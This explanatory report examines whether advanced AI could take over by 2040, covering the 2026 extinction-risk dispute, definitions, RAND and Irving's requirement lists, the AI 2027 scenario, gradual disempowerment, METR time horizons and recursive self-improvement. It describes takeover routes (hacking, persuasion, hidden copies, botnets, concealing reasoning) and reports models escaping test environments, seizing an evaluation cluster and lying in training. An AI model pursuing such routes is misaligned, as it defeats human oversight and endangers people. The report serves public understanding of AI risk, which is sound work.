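# Could advanced AI take over the planet by 2040, and why can experts not say how great the danger is?

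## What would it mean for AI to take over the planet by 2040?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's most important decisions, without people having chosen this or being able to reverse it. The idea goes back at least to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers revolt. In recent years many people who build AI have discussed it as a practical danger, and in the autumn of 2026 they did so in front of a very large public. Some gave odds of human extinction, others replied that nobody can calculate such odds, and a few gave odds while also saying this.

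### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who had spent three years training models at the leading AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported replies from two colleagues who had stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

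Coxon and Hubinger fear later AI systems, not today's. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", and Hubinger made the same reservation, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. They worry above all about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then speeds up that research further.

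Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and then that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported. The two remarks are less contradictory than they sound, since a person can think a danger serious and also think that nobody has a method for measuring it. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and passing on a gut feeling, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, called the percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

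Critics suspected that the warnings were a sales tactic, since both companies are expected to sell shares to the public soon and frightening warnings make a product look powerful. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. That removes one motive in his case, but the colleagues who stayed may still have it. A person's motive also does not determine whether the claim is true.

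The size of a warning's audience does not show whether the warning is true. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, whereas Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) attributes the difference partly to existing public anger about data centres and partly to a cascade, in which people find a claim plausible because they keep seeing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

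Hundreds of scientists and executives, among them Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had already given this warning on 30 May 2023, when they signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. They asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which may be partly why so many people could sign.

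### Takeover, loss of control, disempowerment, extinction

Insiders usually state their odds as a p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios noted that some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A person could consistently think one of these outcomes likely and another very unlikely, so it helps to specify which is meant.

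*Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. Loss of control need not be a large event. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries and pays for them through fraud, and the police shut down copies more slowly than new ones appear. Nobody controls that system, but parliaments still pass laws and armies still obey their generals.

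*Disempowerment* means that people survive but no longer decide the course of events. This could happen by consent. Governments and firms might hand budgets, hiring and military planning to AI systems over twenty years because the systems do the work better, until officials sign decisions they can no longer follow. If voters wanted this and could still take the powers back, people would have given up control without any AI system having seized it.

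AI control of the planet counts as a *takeover* only if people did not choose it and cannot undo it. A takeover is the extreme case of loss of control. It would not necessarily cause human extinction. AI systems that controlled the power stations, factories and weapons might leave people alive and even comfortable, much as people leave animals alone in a nature reserve.

*Extinction* is the death of every human being, and it could happen without a takeover. For example, a small group might kill everyone with a pathogen that an AI system designed at their request, without any AI system ever having governed anything.

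Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, distinguished between loss of control and mass death, which a headline about extinction combines. In a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". He described mass death as a possible next step, in which "most people could die".

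### Who holds power at the end, and how fast they got it

The pathogen case is an example of misuse, in which people use AI to do something terrible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that he thinks human misuse is the higher risk for the next year or two, as Prothom Alo reported. Misuse also includes seizures of power. A general who takes over a state by replacing reluctant soldiers and officials with obedient machines has carried out a coup. A human would still be giving the orders, even if the regime lasted for generations.

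The line between human rule and AI takeover is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. A dictator who rules through AI systems might also lose the ability to overrule them. It seems best to judge by the outcome, regardless of who began it. The outcome is human rule, however bad, as long as some person or group can still overrule the AI systems, and an AI takeover once nobody can, even if a human gave the first instruction.

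A takeover could be sudden or gradual. Coxon envisions a sudden one, in which a system improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. A gradual takeover would need no attack. Deployers face commercial pressure, and many expect early adoption to bring a lasting advantage, so they have reasons to give AI systems more access and spend less on safeguards. Someone would approve each step, without anyone ever approving the combined result.

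The words "without people having chosen this" are hard to apply to a gradual takeover, because people may have agreed to every step towards an outcome they would have refused as a whole. The more natural reading is that they did not choose the outcome, provided that they can no longer turn back, so a gradual takeover counts. But it would be harder to date than a sudden one, since at best we could identify a span of years during which it became irreversible.

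### How developers make an AI agent, and why its aims may go astray

The systems at the centre of this dispute are mostly language models or agents that developers build on them. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. It acquires its abilities through training rather than having them written in by hand. In pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of text and have it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal about language and the world, but it continues whatever text it is given, whether a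 rant or a textbook.

Post-training makes the model more useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that score well. The scores may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps before answering, called a chain of thought, which helps with hard problems.

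On its own, a model only returns an output. It becomes an AI agent when developers add software, called scaffolding, that connects it to tools such as a browser, a terminal or a memory. After a user states a goal, the model writes a first action, and the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes the next action, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or has failed. An agent with the right permissions can move money, open accounts or change the code on a server.

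Developers reward behaviour. They do not insert an aim at any stage, and they cannot fully predict which tendencies the rewards will leave in the weights. Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this arises, one of which is that the reward may be a poor substitute for what people want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones.

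A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still navigate well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old place. Getting the coin and going to that place had earned the same scores during training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which goal the agent had learned.

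Misalignment in this sense is common and usually has nothing to do with power. Whether it could ever lead an AI to take power is a separate question. That question became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems.

### What "by 2040" fixes

"By 2040" means before the end of 2040, about fourteen years from the time of writing. By then, the takeover must have reached the point where people can no longer reverse it. Building an AI system that could take over would not be enough. No one needs to have died by then, and deaths might come years later or never. A gradual takeover would count if people passed the point of no return in 2038, even if they did not realize it until 2045.

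In the September dispute, Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, rather than 2040. These differences are easy to handle because a longer period cannot lower the probability of the same event. Anyone who gives extinction a certain chance by 2036 must give it at least that chance by 2040. No such rule relates the chance of extinction to the chance of takeover. To convert one into the other, one would have to subtract the probability that people use AI to kill everyone and add the probability that AI systems take control but let people live, and Hubinger's post includes neither number.

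Hinton has given similar probabilities for different events and deadlines. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over", with no date. The Conversation reports the same range for extinction within three decades, and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports 20% for catastrophic harm within twenty years. Even ignoring the dates and all human misuse, the first two ranges are equally consistent with every takeover ending in extinction and with only half of them doing so. Hinton calls the figures gut feelings, so it would be unfair to hold him to such arithmetic, but anyone who uses them has to know which event and deadline each one refers to.

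Now that the claim specifies an event and a date, we can divide it into parts and examine each one. Bengio and colleagues distinguish what an AI system can do, its propensity to use those abilities against people's intentions, and the environment in which people deploy it, including the access and permissions they grant. People largely decide that environment, and they can also watch for trouble and fight back, so it fits within a broader question about how people respond. The 2040 deadline adds a separate question about timing.

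A takeover by 2040 would therefore require four things. AI systems would have to become able to take control and keep it against opposition. At least one of them would have to be inclined to try, whether through faulty training or because somebody told it to. People would have to fail to notice, or notice and fail to stop it. And all of this would have to happen before the end of 2040. These conditions are not independent. A more capable system would be harder to stop, and people who had lived through a failed attempt in 2030 would presumably grant AI systems fewer permissions in 2031.

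## What would an AI system need in order to take over?

To take over the planet, AI systems would have to win control and then keep it. Christiano (2026), in the public lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes a world in which AI systems would be in charge of Earth as humans are now, and a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. By that standard, AI would only have to be reliably stronger than whatever people could organise against it.

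An AI system would need more than intelligence to take over. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, written by a professor, complains that some doomsday stories confuse intelligence with power. In a famous thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence turns the whole planet into paperclips. The article points out that the factories would need planning permission, that interest groups would go to court, and that activists would block the bulldozers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the opposing view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction. MIRI expects superintelligence to surpass humans economically, scientifically and militarily, in which case permits, lawsuits and protests would not delay it for long. Perhaps so, but even a very capable AI system would start without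 a factory, an army or a bank account, and it would have to use its abilities to get them while people could still object.

### Planning, money and computers

A takeover would involve many steps, and people would react to each one they noticed. A system that seized whatever it could right away would probably lose it soon after, so it would need to plan over months or years. In an earlier talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said half-measures would be mistakes even from the system's own point of view, because people who notice bad behaviour take stronger precautions against it. A competent system would therefore have to behave well while it was weak.

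A takeover may not require a single system to carry out the whole plan. Companies complete ten-year projects even though few employees stay throughout, and many copies of a model could do the same by sharing records. The copies would need to coordinate, which is a different skill from planning and may be easier or harder for them.

An AI model also needs chips to run, and more chips let more copies work at once. Money can buy chips and electricity, and it can pay people. The simplest way for a system to get computers is to be running in its developer's data centres already. In an interview annotated in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (TheZvi, 2026), Christiano said that developers who go through a rapid burst of self-improvement will quite likely lose control of their systems at some point. If they lost control of a system in their own data centres, it would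 not have to escape to find hardware. In a small precedent, agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation.

Experts disagree about how much computing power an escaped system could control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Other experts find this far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. Hijacked office computers would also be a poor substitute for a data centre, because the largest models run on many specialised chips with very fast links between them. A system that needs more computing is harder to hide, because data centres have fixed locations, and someone can cut their power.

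### Influence over people and power against resistance

Influence over people is the most versatile asset on the list because it can partly replace several of the others. People can do physical tasks that software cannot, such as repairing a turbine or carrying a parcel past a guard. They can also grant permissions, so an official who trusts an AI adviser might hand over access that a hacker would have to steal.

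Persuasion may not work on that scale. Fraudsters and cult leaders have led small groups to do extraordinary things, but a takeover might depend on thousands of people over several years, any one of whom could become suspicious and call a journalist. However, an AI system might not need to deceive most of them. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview published by Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that AI systems could offer technology and other advantages to countries that cooperated. A government could accept such an offer knowing fairly accurately what it would get, and be mistaken only about how the arrangement would end.

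Some people would resist, and the AI systems would have to defeat or outlast them. Shulman mentions cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, mechanical armies, the threat of retaliation with biological weapons, and hidden AI copies that people could never fully eradicate. Christiano's second lecture covered similar methods, including manipulation campaigns, new weapons and commandeered robots, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Hidden copies would help less than the other methods, because a system that only survived on scattered servers would have to grow again before it governed anyone.

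Experts also disagree about whether AI systems would act together. If the many AI systems in the world had different aims, some might expose or fight the others, and many safety proposals rely on one AI system policing another. Shulman worries that this would fail if all of them wanted to take over and saw a chance to act at the same moment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, thinks there may be very few separate minds. He told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on such risks, that one to five companies might each run a million copies of one to three top models, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. Copies of one model would presumably agree easily, but it is much harder to say whether models from rival companies would, and nobody has seen the situation arise.

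### Keeping the machines running

To keep control, an AI system would need some way to run the physical economy without willing human help. Chips fail and have to be replaced, and power stations need fuel and repairs. Chip factories depend on very pure materials and on spare parts from suppliers on several continents. People do nearly all of this work today, so an AI system that lost their cooperation would stop running within weeks or months.

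Robots are the obvious candidate for what an AI system would need. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told CNN that robots able to build energy infrastructure and factories, which then build more robots, would be "a new mechanical life form". He thinks people would pass a point of no return without noticing, and the machines could then refuse to let anyone switch them off. Scripps News, which carried the CNN report, added that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling the Optimus robot to consumers, let alone for having such robots build one another.

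An AI system may not need robots at the start. Human tyrants have run mines and railways with forced labour, and an AI regime could do the same or pay good wages. But forced workers can sabotage the machines, and a ruler who depends on technicians has to keep at least some of them alive and fed. Robots would matter more to whether people kept any leverage under AI rule than to whether that rule could begin. Kokotajlo described the end point as one where "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans."

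### RAND's search for a route to extinction

The best-known attempt to work through such requirements concerns extinction. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer began as something of a sceptic, and wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than AI doom.

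The team asked whether anyone could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They hypothesized that no such scenario exists, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it. They examined three means of destruction, which The Sociable lists as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate damage to the climate).

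They concluded that AI could not currently cause nuclear weapons to be used, because command systems have strict safeguards. According to Gulf News, they added that this could change if governments built AI models into the chain of decisions, or if a model gained unauthorised access. They also thought that some people would probably survive a nuclear winter.

The RAND researchers took pathogens more seriously. They wrote that recent progress in AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens, and ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer considers pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Still, killing everyone would be very hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave about 830,000 alive, many of them in remote places, and the attacker would then have to find them. RAND's scenario also had humans overseeing and carrying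 out the attack. Geoengineering would require enormous industrial production, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

From these cases the team derived four things that AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection meanwhile
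- the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it

They concluded that all this would be immensely hard and that the threats would probably unfold slowly enough for people to respond, but they could not show that extinction was impossible.

Soares would reject the first item. He argues that escaped AI systems that don't care about people, and have almost any goal that more computers would help them achieve, would make the world unsurvivable for humans as a side effect. Some of RAND's reassurance depends on extinction being deliberate, because it is easier to imagine people noticing a campaign to kill everyone than an industrial boom that slowly makes the planet uninhabitable.

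The RAND study is also weaker evidence about takeover than it may seem. Humanity would not be extinct if 830,000 people survived the imaginary plague, but they would not be running the world either, so takeover is easier than extinction in that respect. It is also harder in one way, because a system could in principle kill everyone and then stop working when the power grid failed, whereas a system that takes over has to keep running. The discussion under *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that RAND considered events in the wrong order, because an AI system might gain control first. It could then order some of the people it ruled to make weapons under a false pretext, and it would be in no hurry. If that is right, the difficulty of reaching every last survivor would matter much less, and the main question would be whether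 AI systems could gain control in the first place, which RAND did not set out to answer.

### Irving's four skills

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks a much shorter list would be enough. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he names four types of skill a superintelligent system would need to kill everyone. *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026) summarises them. Hacking would let the system seize computers and move between them. Persuasion would get people to act on its behalf. It would also have to conceal its thoughts from people, which Irving says is increasingly common in the latest and most capable models. Planning and coordination between agents would multiply the effect of the other three. He adds that these skills are very close to what AI companies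 deliberately train for.

The list contains no robots, laboratories or weapons. RAND treats control over physical systems as a condition that AI would have to meet, while Irving seems to think a sufficiently skilled hacker and persuader would gain it along the way. There is some support for each view. Human criminals have gained access to a great deal through passwords and persuasion, but they have never come close to controlling a country's power plants for years.

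Irving's list of four skills looks incomplete for a takeover. The skills might be enough to cause a catastrophe, which is what he asks about, but to keep control afterwards, an AI system would also need people or machines to maintain its chips. It would have to use the skills to gain a loyal workforce or build an automated one. This could happen, but it adds a long and visible stage to the process.

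### The story of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to help build the next. Agent-1 speeds up the company's research by 50%. Its successor, Agent-2, never stops learning, and the safety team suspects that it could copy itself to other servers and evade detection if it had internet access. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and the US government becomes closely involved in the company.

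By the following month OpenBrain has Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best software engineers working at thirty times human speed. Agent-3 lies to get higher scores in training. The safety team sees fewer lies over time but cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or just better at lying. Agent-3 then helps build Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at fifty times human speed, and they make a year's progress every week. Employees begin to defer to Agent-4. It understands that its goals differ from its makers', and it plans to design Agent-5 to serve its own goals.

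The safety team finds evidence of this, though not proof, and someone leaks its memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of ten executives and officials has to decide whether to freeze Agent-4 while China is two months behind. *AI 2027* has two endings and treats the second as more plausible. In the first, the committee slows down, OpenBrain builds models that people can understand, and a small group of humans stays in charge. In the second, the committee presses on and Agent-5 wins the government's trust. Competition with China then persuades both countries to let AI systems rapidly build factories and robots. Once these can run without people, the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

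The most believable part of the story seems to be that the AI has to steal very little. Its developer gives it computers, and politicians give it robots because they fear a rival. Agent-4's main act of treachery takes place inside a research project that nobody else can follow. But the story also depends on a lot going right for the AI, including an industrial build-out that takes about three years and is faster than any in history. A slower build-out would leave AI systems dependent on human technicians for longer, giving people more time to find out what they had built.

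### A takeover in which nobody attacks

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI system scheming. It first asks why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The paper argues that a more important reason is that the systems have always needed people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without coercion. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so the worst ones tend to die out along with the communities that adopt them.

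AI could remove this dependence through ordinary competition. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets AI systems decide. An AI worker needs no sleep and takes only computing power to copy, while employers of humans face minimum wages and payroll taxes. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which makes automating those jobs more attractive. As wages shrink, a smaller share of spending reflects what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies that earn those profits can spend some of them on lobbying for more automation.

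Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares or a basic income, but they direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many struggle to meet basic needs. They stress that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. A thousand systems that work as intended, each serving a firm that wants to beat its competitors, could together produce the same outcome.

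The process is hard to test because it has no decisive event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as a risk that arises from many agents and from AI's deep integration into society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted, even though the disruption they describe might interrupt it. One could also object that rich people who can vote are not obviously powerless. If they could still tax AI companies or order them to stop, the process would not amount to a takeover.

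Kulveit's route requires no secret plan or war, but it does require more widespread automation than the other routes. Machines would have to be better value than people in almost every role, including the jobs that keep machines running. Otherwise, workers in power stations and ports could still strike, and governments would still have to bargain with them. The argument about robots and factories therefore applies here too, but as an assumption about the economy rather than as the last step of a plot.

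### Laboratories, weapons and human hands

Many scientists find the physical parts of these stories the least convincing. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told CNN that making a dangerous virus is like building with Lego without instructions. Sequence, temperature and environment all matter, and one misplaced piece can make it collapse. If a good design were enough, he said, drug development would be very easy. He also noted that knowledge about chemical weapons is public, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the supply chains.

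Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, similarly pointed out that the control systems of nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a USB drive.

The usual reply is that an AI system could work through people. Stuxnet illustrates this fairly well, since physical isolation gives little protection when someone carries an infected drive inside. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, observed that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run. He finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking one of them into making and releasing a pathogen. Soares thinks an AI system with access to an automated laboratory might not need to trick anyone.

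This reply addresses the lack of hands, but not really Xing's main point. Skilled biologists have hands, and their experiments still fail constantly because nobody can predict from a design exactly how living matter will behave. An AI system would presumably also have to learn from failed attempts, which takes time and materials and gives other people a chance to notice. A superintelligence might need far fewer attempts, but nobody knows how many fewer, and Xing calls it "handwaving" to fill that gap by appealing to an intelligence too great to understand. Khlaaf similarly complains that a claim nobody could ever disprove is closer to religion than to science. Soares replies that the details don't matter, because a self-improving AI would come up with methods beyond human imagination. That may be true, but it gives us no way to tell whether a takeover would be easy or impossible, so it does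 little to settle the argument.

Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one contributor to an *MIT Technology Review* analysis sees no realistic route from present-day capabilities to everyone's death. Coxon would probably agree, since he places the danger in later systems. Those systems might also enter a very different economy. In his earlier talk, Christiano described the path to catastrophe he considered most likely. Before anything bad happens, AI systems already design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most code, make most trades, and do most of the monitoring and law enforcement. People have given them this work for ordinary commercial reasons. He thinks that if all these systems then wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. He says this is true even in his optimistic futures, where they do not want to.

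Xing's obstacles are serious for an AI system that has to break into the physical economy from outside, but they would matter much less to systems that already ran the laboratories and managed the supply chains. How much protection they offer in 2040 therefore depends largely on how much of that work people have handed over to AI by then.

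## Could AI be capable enough before 2040?

A takeover by 2040 is plausible only if AI improves quickly, as it has recently. GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes, with a 50% success rate. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the same success rate on tasks that take a person more than five hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

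METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, calls this length a model's time horizon. The figures above come from a set of 228 tasks in research and software engineering that METR (2026) introduced in January. METR times skilled people on each task or estimates how long they would need. An AI agent then attempts the same task, and METR scores the result.

Models complete nearly all of the shortest tasks and fail most of the longest. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

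p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. The same curve gives horizons for higher success rates. If b is 1, for example, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% success has only a one-hour horizon at 80%.

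A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a task in a few minutes rather than work for five hours. The horizon also doesn't show that the model could replace an employee for an afternoon, because few employers would accept a 50% chance of failure on every assignment.

The estimates are also rough. METR puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When it switched from an older set of 170 tasks to the new one, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

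### How much depends on the doubling time

The best horizon has grown roughly exponentially, which means it doubles at fairly regular intervals. The doubling time depends on the starting year. METR finds a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, settled on 4 to 4.5 months, which is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

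These rates soon lead to very different projections. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and shows when the 50% horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours) if each rate held.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| 131 days | 7-fold | September 2027 | December 2028 |
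| 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 | June 2030 |

Forecasts for 2028 depend almost entirely on the choice of doubling time. The choice matters much less for 2040, because even at the slowest rate the horizon reaches a working year a decade before that. To stay below a working year until the end of 2040, the horizon would have to double only about every 21 months, less than a third as fast as its average since 2019.

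This is weaker support for an early date than it looks. Extending the slowest trend to the end of 2040 gives a horizon of nearly 800,000 working years, and it is hard to say what a task that long would be. The projection therefore depends on whether growth continues long enough and whether success at METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work.

Growth could slow soon. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, attributes the recent speed largely to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful outputs. Companies could increase it very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power, but they can't once it takes up a large part. The post therefore predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. But people who relied on the slow trend have already had to revise their forecasts. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*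 that this trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month after publishing forecasts for the year, the researcher thought the ones on software engineering were much too conservative.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the link between benchmark results and ordinary work. He points out that a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, while real work is usually messier. He compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the models manage far shorter tasks there. The length of task that models could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

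Naam's two complaints have very different consequences for 2040. If real horizons are sixteen times shorter than measured ones but grow equally fast, they lag by four doublings, a delay of about one year at the fastest rate and two at the slowest. Slower growth would undermine the forecasts much more, because the gap would widen every year. But four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term rate, and OpenAI's staff may have given the models harder work as the models improved.

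### A second measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. It does not depend on how long tasks take people. According to Epoch, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since late 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year, without any obvious further acceleration.

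A point on this scale has no natural meaning, but it can be related to the computing power and algorithms used to train a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists and METR researchers, estimates from Epoch's data that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 15 points. It also cites estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Together these trends would add about 17 points a year, nearly 10 from computing power and about 7 from algorithms.

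That is reasonably close to the observed rise. The match isn't independent confirmation, because researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever computing power doesn't explain. Still, it suggests that if companies stopped adding computing power and nothing else changed, progress would continue at less than half its recent speed. However, AI could start doing the work of improving algorithms.

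### How AI could speed up its own development

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers could together form a self-improvement loop, without any one program rewriting its own code. It adds that AI help with research is not by itself evidence of such a loop.

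In rough outline, AI agents in the loop would propose a change to a training method, write the code, try the change on a small model and read the results. Most changes would fail, but a few would let the company train a better model on the same chips. The company would then use that model in the next round, where it would do more of the research or do it faster. The whole cycle has to speed up, because if coding takes no time but every experiment still takes a month, the agents will spend most of their time waiting for results.

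Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that making the algorithms 1% more efficient raises the Epoch index by about 0.065 points. If a full point added 15% to a company's research effort, 0.065 points would add about 1%. Historically, 1% more effort has eventually produced about 1% more efficiency, so each gain would lead to another of the same size. If a point added more than 15%, each gain would be larger than the last, and if it added less, the acceleration would fade.

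Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per index point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

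The gap between 9% and 15% is less reassuring than it looks, because the threshold depends heavily on how much progress extra research produces. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a September paper whose authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It cites estimates that 1% more research effort yields 1.2% to 1.9% more progress. At 1.9%, the threshold in Cunningham's model would fall to about 8%, below the generous estimate of 9%. Combining numbers from two papers is crude, but it shows that the available data can exclude very little.

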